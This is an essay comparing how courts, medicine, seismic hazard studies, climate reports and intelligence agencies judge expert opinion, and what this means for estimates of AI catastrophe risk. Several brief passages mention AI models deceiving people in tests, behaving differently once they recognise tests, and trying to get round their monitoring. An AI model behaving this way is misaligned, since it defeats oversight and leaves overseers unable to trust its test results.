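James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a blood-pressure test for lying. The trial judge refused, and in 1923 an appeals court agreed, because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field. Many American courts used this standard for the next seventy years. It meant judges did not have to assess the science themselves, but it could exclude a sound new method and admit an unsound one that its field accepted.

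Some courts were more permissive about predictions. In a Texas case that reached the Supreme Court in 1983, two psychiatrists who had never examined Thomas Barefoot told a jury that he would be violent again, and one claimed to be 100% certain. The jury sentenced him to death. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that at least two in three long-term predictions of violence were wrong, but the Court allowed such testimony and left juries and opposing lawyers to deal with bad predictions.

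In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye standard in federal courts, and that trial judges must check that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. According to the committee notes on the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), none of these factors is decisive. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, the judges complained that they had received only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and "assurances of reliability", which was no longer enough.

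The best-known ruling on unsupported opinion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, a city electrician in Georgia, often had to put his hands and arms into transformer coolant, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and his experts testified that the PCBs had probably contributed, although he had smoked for about eight years and both his parents had smoked.

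The experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In two of these, the researchers declined to link the deaths they saw to PCBs. The third concerned mineral oil and didn't mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

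The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. It said that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert" (Latin for "he himself said it"). Joiner's experts had cited studies but hadn't explained how the studies led to their conclusion. The Court objected that nobody had explained why results from the mice studied should apply to Joiner, but it didn't rule out animal studies in general.

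Justice John Paul Stevens dissented from this part of the ruling. He didn't think it was unscientific for experienced professionals to reach a conclusion by weighing all the available evidence, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks. His point matters for any field that relies on many weak clues. Four independent studies with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 5, so a judge who dismisses them one at a time may miss a fairly strong case. A law review article, *From Barefoot to Daubert to Joiner*, argues that the Supreme Court itself offered little more than ipse dixit for its conflicting rulings in *Barefoot* and *Joiner*.

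In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill or experience. The case concerned an engineer who had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. Courts still accept experience as a basis for testimony. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, and suggested asking whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation. But according to the notes in the U.S. Code, a witness who relies on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. The more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more readily a judge should exclude the opinion.

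Under the current Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024), written by the reporter for the judicial committee responsible for the rule, recounts the committee's six years of work on the amendment, which took effect in December 2023. Many judges had been leaving it to juries to decide whether experts had enough data and had applied their methods properly, and the committee wanted judges to decide this first. The committee also warned forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their methods are subjective. The amendment's practical effect is unclear. Eighteen months after it took effect, the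 law firm DiCello Levitt reported in *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* that courts and lawyers still disagreed about whether the rule had substantially changed.

### Admissible evidence can still be weak

In American courts, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert (admissibility), and the jury decides how much to believe the expert (weight). A judge can admit two experts who contradict each other, because each side has to show only that its expert's opinion is reliable enough to hear, not that it is correct. If an expert has enough data but hasn't read every study on the subject, the judge should normally let the jury hear the opinion and decide how much the omission matters.

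An opinion can have evidential weight even if a court excludes it. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that courts deliberately exclude some good evidence, such as rumours about where a defendant was. A rumour can make guilt more probable, but a jury may give it too much weight, and nobody can question its source.

Courts also have a special reason to distrust opinions without grounds. A lawyer can approach one expert after another until somebody agrees with the client. That expert's conclusion alone is very weak evidence, like the alarm that the television producer found by phoning around. A researcher who voices alarm without prompting wasn't selected this way.

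### When experts must give their reasons

Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires an expert hired by a party to provide a written report before trial. The report must contain all the opinions the expert will give, the "basis and reasons" for them, and the facts or data the expert considered. It must also list the expert's qualifications, publications from the past ten years and testimony from the past four, and state how much the expert is being paid.

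Even so, Rule 705 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert testify to an opinion before describing the facts behind it. Lawyers used to have to recite all the assumed facts in one long hypothetical question, which confused juries and let lawyers argue their case in the middle of the evidence. The current rule works because the other side already has the expert's written report and can make the expert disclose the underlying facts during cross-examination. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement about extinction is a little like an opinion given before its grounds, but the signatories didn't file a report with it, and readers can't cross-examine them.

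The UK Supreme Court was blunter in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016). It said that experts must explain the basis of their evidence unless they are simply reporting what they saw or felt. An earlier Scottish judge had said that bare assertion "carries little weight", but the court thought this was too mild and called it "worthless". Tracey Kennedy, who won the case, was a home carer in Glasgow who had slipped on an icy path on her way to a client in December 2010 and injured her wrist. An engineer testified that her employer could have given her attachments for her boots. He cited research on how well they grip, including an American study in which they reduced falls among elderly people by 90%, and named other employers that supplied them.

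The UK Supreme Court quoted this passage in *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2023), but it also protected an expert who had given little explanation for his opinion. Peter Griffiths had fallen ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey. A microbiologist concluded that the hotel's food or drink had probably caused the illness, but hardly explained why he had ruled out a meal before the flight and another in the local town as causes. The holiday company, TUI, presented no expert of its own, didn't cross-examine him, and attacked his report only in its closing argument. The trial judge dismissed the claim.

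The UK Supreme Court found this unfair because the microbiologist never had a proper chance to answer the criticisms, and Griffiths won. The judges distinguished an opinion with no reasoning from one whose reasoning only seems inadequate. For smaller claims, they recommended sending the expert focused written questions. Likewise, someone who thinks a researcher's reasons for alarm or calm are too brief should ask for more before concluding that the researcher has none.

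### Why medicine put opinion last

The founders of evidence-based medicine wanted doctors to rely on systematic research instead of the views of eminent colleagues. *Evidence from expert opinion Definition*, by JBI, an organisation that trains people to review medical research, calls their rejection of opinion "brutally explicit". In 1979 a Canadian task force on health checks ranked types of evidence and put expert opinion at the bottom, and many later rankings did the same.

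Medicine ranks research above a doctor's opinion because systematic methods make bias and chance less likely to mislead people, and because published methods let others check the result. A doctor relying on memory may more easily remember the patients who recovered than those who didn't, and her colleagues can't check her recollections.

In 1992 the cardiologist Elliott Antman and colleagues tested how well experts kept up with research on heart attacks. They pooled the results of randomised trials year by year and compared them with what textbooks and review articles recommended at the time. Experts began recommending clot-dissolving drugs for routine use about 13 years after the pooled trials showed that the drugs saved lives. Many also kept recommending routine use of lidocaine, a heart-rhythm drug, although the trials had never shown that it prevented deaths.

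In a companion analysis, Joseph Lau and colleagues (1992) found that by 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had already shown that the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase reduced deaths. Experts could have read these trials, but nobody had combined their results. Researchers then ran another 25 trials with 34,542 patients, many of whom went without the drug.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed a different mistake, the inference that drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. Many doctors had inferred this because patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The researchers randomly gave 1,498 patients either a placebo or one of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

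These drugs more than doubled the death rate, although the doctors who had prescribed them reasoned from two true premises. The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats, and patients with extra heartbeats did die more often, but it didn't follow that the drugs would reduce deaths. Stating the reasons for an opinion doesn't make it correct, though it did let the researchers identify the step that needed a trial.

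### What evidence does the opinion summarise?

Many medical committees now use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in the evidence about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. It has no separate level for expert opinion. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Committees lower the rating if, for instance, the studies conflict, are too small or involve different patients from those the committee is considering, and they can raise it if an effect is very large.

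Under this system, a committee should ask an expert what he has seen. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, give the example of a surgeon who says that he operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer and none died of it. That statement is evidence, but if he says that the operation is effective, he is giving an opinion, which may not follow from those 100 cases because the men might have survived without surgery.

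Schünemann and colleagues used this distinction in a guideline on a rare disease that causes blood clots throughout the body. They had little research, so they gave experts a structured form asking how many patients they had treated and how large each treatment's effects had been. They combined the answers and rated the result as very low certainty, because memories can be biased and there were few cases. Using the combined answers was still better than letting each doctor rely on even fewer cases.

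They are more critical of a guideline on traditional Chinese medicine for skin problems. Its experts voted on recommendations after considering research, theory and their own experience, but the published guideline doesn't show which evidence supported each recommendation. Readers of a survey of AI researchers have the same difficulty when they see only the totals.

The label "expert opinion" can also hide good evidence. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 69 guidelines that used the label. They applied it to 907 of their 2,390 recommendations and gave no reason in 91% of those cases. The evidence they cited came mostly from studies that hadn't addressed the guideline's exact question, and 40% came from randomised trials. Readers who took "expert opinion" to mean a guess would often have been wrong.

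No amount of evidence removes the need for judgement. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, reject the usual division between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines because both kinds need consensus. A trial may show precisely how much longer patients live with chemotherapy, but a guideline panel must still decide whether a few extra weeks are worth the side effects.

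### Treatments that need no trial

Doctors didn't need a randomised trial to learn that insulin saves people in a diabetic coma. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a well-known satirical paper on the lack of such trials for parachutes. Paul Glasziou and colleagues (2007) argued that when a treatment's effect is large and quick compared with the usual course of a disease, bias is an implausible explanation. As a rough guide, they suggested that bias alone seldom produces a tenfold difference in outcomes.

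This exception depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. Doctors had watched many people die without insulin, and everyone knows what usually happens to people who fall from aeroplanes. But when an expert says that building superintelligent AI is as obviously dangerous as jumping without a parachute, nobody has seen what happens after such an AI is built. The expert may be right, but other experts find the danger far from obvious, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

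### Parts that carry over to AI

The legal demand for reasons applies well to AI risk. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion gives a listener some reason to believe it, even if she knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman shows that one more fact can easily remove that reason. In his example, a driver resting with her eyes closed hears a man describe the passing cars, and reasonably believes him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. Cross-examination can reveal this sort of problem, but readers of a signed statement about AI risk cannot cross-examine the people who signed it.

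The objection in *Joiner* also applies to AI risk, because researchers often run experiments on today's models and draw conclusions about far more capable ones. In the study that Lohn cites, models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That result doesn't by itself show that people would lose control of a superintelligent system, just as the experiments on injected mice didn't show what had caused Joiner's cancer. An expert who uses it should explain why it would hold for systems with different abilities and better safeguards.

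CAST shows how reassuring evidence can mislead. Companies can't measure how many catastrophes a safety method prevents, so they measure how models behave in tests. A model that misbehaves less often in tests after training may have become safer, or it may have learned to recognise tests. An expert who calls it safe on this evidence is relying on a substitute measure, as doctors did when they judged heart drugs by whether they reduced extra heartbeats.

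It would also help to distinguish evidence from opinion, as Schünemann and colleagues do. An engineer who reports that a model tried to get round its monitoring in 3 of 200 tests gives evidence that others can weigh for themselves. If she says only that the model is dangerous, they have to trust her judgement. English courts also have a useful rule that, where experts disagree, an expert's report must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view. Under that rule, researchers who put the risk of extinction at 99%, or at zero, would have to explain why they think so many colleagues are wrong.

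### Parts that don't

Medicine's preference for randomised trials can't fully apply to AI risk, because there is only one world, so a trial of superintelligent AI would have no control group. Researchers can run trials on narrower questions, but the results may go out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence describes a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools from early 2025 made software developers a little slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, some developers dropped out or changed the tasks they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

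The blog's author is more alarmed about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but sympathises with their demand for scientific evidence. The author thinks that governments that relaxed their standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But the author also fears that strict standards could make governments act too slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed and 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. AI could become dangerous in much less time.

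The courts' treatment of failed claims is an even poorer model for AI policy. When a claimant can't prove his case, the court usually leaves things as they were. This can be unjust, since Joiner may have been right about the PCBs, but the law settles in advance who loses when the evidence is inadequate. A government that waits for proof of danger lets companies keep building more capable systems, which is as much a choice as stopping them.

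Officials can't decide who should bear the burden of proof just by copying a court. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI. Medicines regulators place it on the manufacturer, who has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Neither arrangement follows from the evidence about AI, so each needs its own justification.

### How much proof a decision needs

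The proof that a decision requires should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim costs *A*, wrongly rejecting it costs *B*, and the claim has probability *p*. The expected cost of accepting it is (1 − *p*)*A*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is *pB*. It is better to accept the claim when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. If failing to take a needed precaution is 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary one, a probability above 1% is enough to justify the precaution.

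Precautions usually reduce a risk without removing it, so an official also needs to know how well they work. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and has a 1% probability, so the expected loss is £100 billion. The official is considering independent safety tests and a long halt to AI development.

| | Safety tests | Long halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £1 billion | £200 billion |
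| Reduction in the risk | One tenth | One half |
| Expected saving at a 1% risk | £10 billion | £50 billion |
| Worth the cost if the risk is above | 0.1% | 4% |

If the risk is 1%, the tests are worth ten times their cost, but the halt is worth only a quarter of its cost. An official could therefore approve the tests without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 10%, but would need to know before ordering a halt. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' final median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Given the figures in the table, both groups should want the tests, but only the concerned group should want the halt.

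The result depends just as much on the size of the loss. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 times as large, the halt is worthwhile at any risk above 0.04%, and the sceptics should want it too. A large enough possible loss doesn't justify every policy, because a halt could also increase the risk, for instance by letting less careful developers catch up, and a larger possible loss would then make the halt worse. An expert's p(doom) doesn't show whether a halt would halve the risk or increase it, so the case for an expensive policy needs separate evidence on that, probably from people who know about regulation and international politics.

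GRADE, a framework medical panels use to make recommendations, normally discourages strong recommendations when the evidence is poor, but it allows a few exceptions. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment that might save a patient in a life-threatening emergency. It may strongly advise against a treatment that offers a modest benefit but might cause catastrophic harm, or one whose benefit is poorly supported and whose harm or cost is certain and high. People who want to restrict AI could appeal to the first two exceptions, and their opponents could appeal to the third.

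A judge can order a company to stop doing something before a full trial if waiting might cause irreparable harm. The judge considers how likely the claimant is to win and how much the order would hurt each side, and often requires the claimant to put up money in case the order proves unjustified. The order usually lasts only until the court has heard the evidence. A government could restrict AI development on similar terms, with a fixed date for reviewing what researchers have learned.

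## How engineering, climate science and intelligence record expert judgement

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant need to know how strongly an earthquake might shake it, including earthquakes so rare that nobody has recorded one near the site. Climate scientists estimate the effects of warming that hasn't happened yet, and intelligence analysts assess weapons that governments hide. Like AI researchers, all three groups have little data, but they work under written rules about how experts reach a judgement and what they must record.

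### Earthquakes near nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two large studies used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors asked a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out a better procedure. The committee published its recommendations in 1997, and the current version is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

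Everyone in a SSHAC study has a defined role. Resource experts describe a set of data and its limitations without arguing for a conclusion. Proponents argue for a particular model, such as one of how shaking weakens with distance, and defend it against challenges. Evaluators question both groups, examine the other models that scientists have proposed, and decide which to use. An evaluator may temporarily act as a proponent for his own model, as long as everyone present knows about the switch and he returns to judging impartially. NRC reports that evaluators who did this sometimes pointed out weaknesses in their own models, or even advised against using them.

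The evaluators then assign a weight to each model they keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model implies a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dangerous shaking and another implies 1 in 2,000. If the evaluators give them weights of 70% and 30%, the average is about 1 in 4,500. The evaluators must justify both weights in their report and explain why they left out any other model. A reader who finds the second model unconvincing can then use the first model's figure of 1 in 10,000.

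The evaluators try to cover the whole range of technically defensible interpretations, but they shouldn't give a tiny weight to a model they consider indefensible just to appear inclusive.

SSHAC also guards against anchoring. Early calculations show the evaluators which assumptions matter most, but NRC suggests presenting the results only as multiples of a reference case. The evaluators can then see that one assumption doubles the shaking without learning the actual figure. Knowing that figure might tempt them to adjust their models towards a result they expect. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament showed participants earlier estimates of AI risk.

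An independent panel reviews the study from start to finish. Its members judge whether the evaluators considered the relevant evidence and justified their choices, not whether they agree with the result. NRC admits that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range. NRC bases its confidence on the procedure and the reviewers' approval, and a regulator may still reject the study.

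Organisers of a study of AI risk could adopt these roles now. Someone like Yampolskiy could argue for near-certain doom and someone like LeCun for negligible risk, while other people evaluated each argument and recorded why they accepted or rejected it. This would suit AI researchers who are better at building a case than at judging it.

The harder part would be agreeing on which arguments about AI risk are defensible. Seismologists have earthquake records and agree on much of the physics. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants relied on theoretical arguments that the sceptics dismissed as thought experiments. The choice of evaluators might therefore largely determine the result. Organisers would need evaluators from both camps, and might have to publish two sets of weights.

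They would also have to decide whether to represent the range of experts' views or the range of defensible interpretations. NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which adapts SSHAC to other technical subjects, describes the goal as representing the range of the technical community's views. The two goals differ because a view about AI may be more or less popular than the evidence and arguments for it justify.

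### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

SSHAC relies on evaluators to judge models, whereas the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights the experts themselves. Experts answer the questions of interest along with some seed questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organisers do or soon will. For each seed question, an expert typically gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form a 90% range.

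Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, each about a percentage. All three give 50 as their middle value every time. Lena always gives a range of 20 to 80, Omar 35 to 65, and Tom 45 to 55. The true answers are 12, 37, 41, 46, 48, 52, 54, 58, 63 and 88.

An expert's three numbers divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures how far the results depart from this with

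*D* = 2*n* × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *n* is the number of questions, *p* is the expected share of answers in an interval, *s* is the actual share, and the sum covers all four intervals. For Lena and Omar, the shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and *D* is 0.89. For Tom they are 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and *D* is 15.

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. A standard approximation, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives 0.83 for Lena and Omar but 0.0018 for Tom, whose 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten.

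An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. It is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the intervals, where *p* is the probability assigned to an interval and *r* is the share of the scale it covers. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

| Expert | 90% range | True answers inside | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
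|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 20–80 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 22.1% |
| Omar | 35–65 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.658 | 77.5% |
| Tom | 45–55 | 4 of 10 | 0.0018 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0.4% |

Omar gets 3.5 times Lena's weight because he was as well calibrated as she was, with ranges half as wide. Tom's ranges were the most informative, but they were wrong so often that he gets almost no weight. In practice, analysts often set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it, which would probably exclude Tom. They then use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest.

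### Does weighting by performance work?

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the classical model and reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, Cooke's term for well calibrated.

Weights based on a set of questions will do well on those same questions. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weighting had a higher average product of calibration and informativeness than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

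Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of them. It won by being more informative, but its average calibration score on the test questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. The loss is modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, but an official who worries mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

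They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If no expert was consistently better than the others, shuffling should have made little difference to how much scores varied within a panel. Scores varied far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts were consistently better than their colleagues, at least on questions from their own field.

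One of the seed questions concerned 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that US inspectors had tested for *Salmonella*. When 48 experts estimated how many had tested positive, the average of their middle values was 533, but the true number was 200. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions and then taking the middle value gave a figure close to 200, with either equal or performance-based weights. Across 570 predictions, the errors from simply averaging middle values were typically 1.65 times as large as those from the best version of performance weighting. (The paper calls this a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of about 39%.)

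Critics found weaker support for performance weighting with other tests. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur about 21% of the time if the methods were equally good. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, because removing a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight in predicting the answer to that same question.

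Their objection is reasonable, and the later evidence favours performance weighting. But Cooke invented the method and has taken part in much of the research supporting it, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the tests on new studies.

### Why seed questions may fail for catastrophe

AI researchers could easily write seed questions, such as what percentage of a set of tasks an unreleased model will complete, and learn the answers within weeks. But someone who answers these questions well may still be a poor judge of whether people would lose control of a much more capable system.

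The beef question worked as a seed because it resembled the experts' task, estimating how people get ill from food. Nobody has a similar set of questions about past AI catastrophes. Even the shuffling test shows only that experts who do well on some questions with known answers also tend to do well on others.

The choice of weights could greatly change the combined estimate. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.1%. The combined estimate is 18% if the first expert gets 90% of the weight based on answers to seed questions about AI progress, and 2% if the second does. The result would then depend on who had better predicted benchmark scores, although in the 2022 tournament there was almost no link between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

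Seed questions could still show which experts are overconfident. If an expert's 90% ranges for next year's AI capabilities keep missing the actual results, readers should be wary when the same expert gives a narrow range for the risk of extinction. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, similarly treat success on checkable questions as a test that any reliable source of estimates must pass, but not as proof that the estimates are right. When they used language models as panellists, the models predicted checkable results well, but disagreed most with human panels about the distant future and open-ended quantities.

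Organisers should therefore publish experts' scores next to their estimates of catastrophic risk, but not weight the estimates by those scores. Performance weighting is more defensible for questions about AI capabilities over the next year or two.

### Private estimates and discussion

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which relies on discussion instead of scores. Before the meeting, the organisers compile a dossier of the evidence. A facilitator trains the experts in giving probabilities, and each expert privately writes down estimates. The group then sees everyone's estimates, discusses why they differ and agrees on a single probability distribution.

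The facilitator asks the experts what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, so they don't have to end up agreeing with each other. Standard forms record the private estimates, the main arguments and the final distribution, so a reader can see how far the final distribution is from each expert's own estimate.

The IDEA protocol asks for private estimates both before and after discussion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who use it to estimate AI risks, describe it as a modified version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons. IDEA has four steps:

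1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify the question, look for evidence and make a first estimate privately.
2. **Discuss.** They see one another's estimates without names, and compare their evidence and their interpretations of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. One expert might say 10 to 40, with a best guess of 20 and 50% confidence. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, the organisers can stretch it to a common confidence level, such as 80%. They multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives a range of 4 to 52.

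AI researchers could immediately start collecting private estimates in two rounds, one before discussion and one after. The first round would be close to each expert's inside view, and the second would show how much the discussion changed it. A survey with only one round can't separate an expert's inside view from the effect of discussion.

The single distribution used in the Sheffield method would be harder to justify for AI catastrophe. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had medians of 20% and 0.12%. An impartial observer who gave them equal weight would say about 10%, which would not fairly describe either group. Another observer could just as reasonably side with either group, so a report should keep both distributions.

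These methods also take time. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that one assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years. The NRC regards every SSHAC study as a snapshot and has a procedure for deciding whether new evidence requires an update. AI changes faster than a nuclear plant does, so a panel on AI risk might need to recheck its conclusions before it had finished writing them up.

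### Evidence, agreement and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has hundreds of authors who need to express uncertainty in the same way. Under its 2010 guidance note, they rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

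Confidence, like Keynes's weight, depends partly on how much evidence there is, and it is not a probability. IPCC authors express probability on a separate likelihood scale, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. They normally use this scale only when the evidence is good enough to support a probability. They may report a low-confidence finding if it concerns something important, but they should explain why they are including it.

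The guidance allows two teams to choose different levels of confidence for the same combination of evidence and agreement. Each chapter should therefore contain a traceable account of the evidence and how the authors reached their ratings.

Authors haven't always followed the IPCC's rules. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed work the panel had done under an earlier version of the guidance. It found that some authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence, such as the claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. They had also attached confidence levels to statements too vague to disprove. The council wanted authors to give a traceable account of their ratings, and to use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

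Reports on AI risk would improve if they rated the evidence and expert agreement for each claim separately. They might list robust evidence and high agreement for the claim that some current models deceive people in tests, but probably limited evidence and low agreement for the claim that people would lose control of far more capable systems. A reader who saw only one figure for p(doom) would miss this difference.

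Rating evidence and agreement separately would also make signed statements easier to interpret. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI showed agreement but gave no evidence. Researchers may agree only because they rely on the same few arguments, so the traceable account would need to explain where their views came from.

The IPCC's method works less well where the evidence is private. It relies mainly on published research, but AI companies keep many of their test results to themselves. The IPCC's major reports also come out several years apart, which would be far too slow for AI.

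If applied strictly, the guidance would discourage most authors from giving any probability of AI catastrophe. That would avoid false precision, but an official deciding between safety tests and a long halt needs at least a rough idea of whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%. A report could give a wide range, label it low confidence and explain its basis.

### Intelligence analysis after Iraq

In October 2002, days before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons. The agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and listed this among their high-confidence judgements. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

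In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major judgements in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. One cause was that analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the committee called layering. If a conclusion needs three steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, there is only a 51% chance that all three are right. An analyst who treats each step as settled before starting the next will be far too confident in the conclusion.

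Some of the evidence was also thin. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons depended heavily on one defector, codenamed Curveball, whose statements reached American analysts through German intelligence. He later admitted he had made the story up.

The agencies had also disagreed about some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about enrichment machines, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, and they were right. The classified estimate recorded their dissent. The public version left out which agencies disagreed, and it turned some sentences that had begun with "we judge" into statements of fact.

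Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for analysts' reports. Analysts must describe how good their sources are and separate their own assumptions and judgements from what the sources reported. They should consider alternative explanations, explain any change in their judgements, and where appropriate name the developments that would make them more or less certain.

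US Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for their judgement. To prevent confusion, it bars them from stating both in the same sentence. It also assigns percentages to the words for likelihood, but these percentages differ from the IPCC's.

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
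| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest category | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Neither scale suits extinction risk. A one-in-a-million chance and a 0.9% chance both fall in the IPCC's lowest category, although the second is 9,000 times as high. Experts on AI risk would do better to give numbers, and to write very small ones as odds such as 1 in 10,000.

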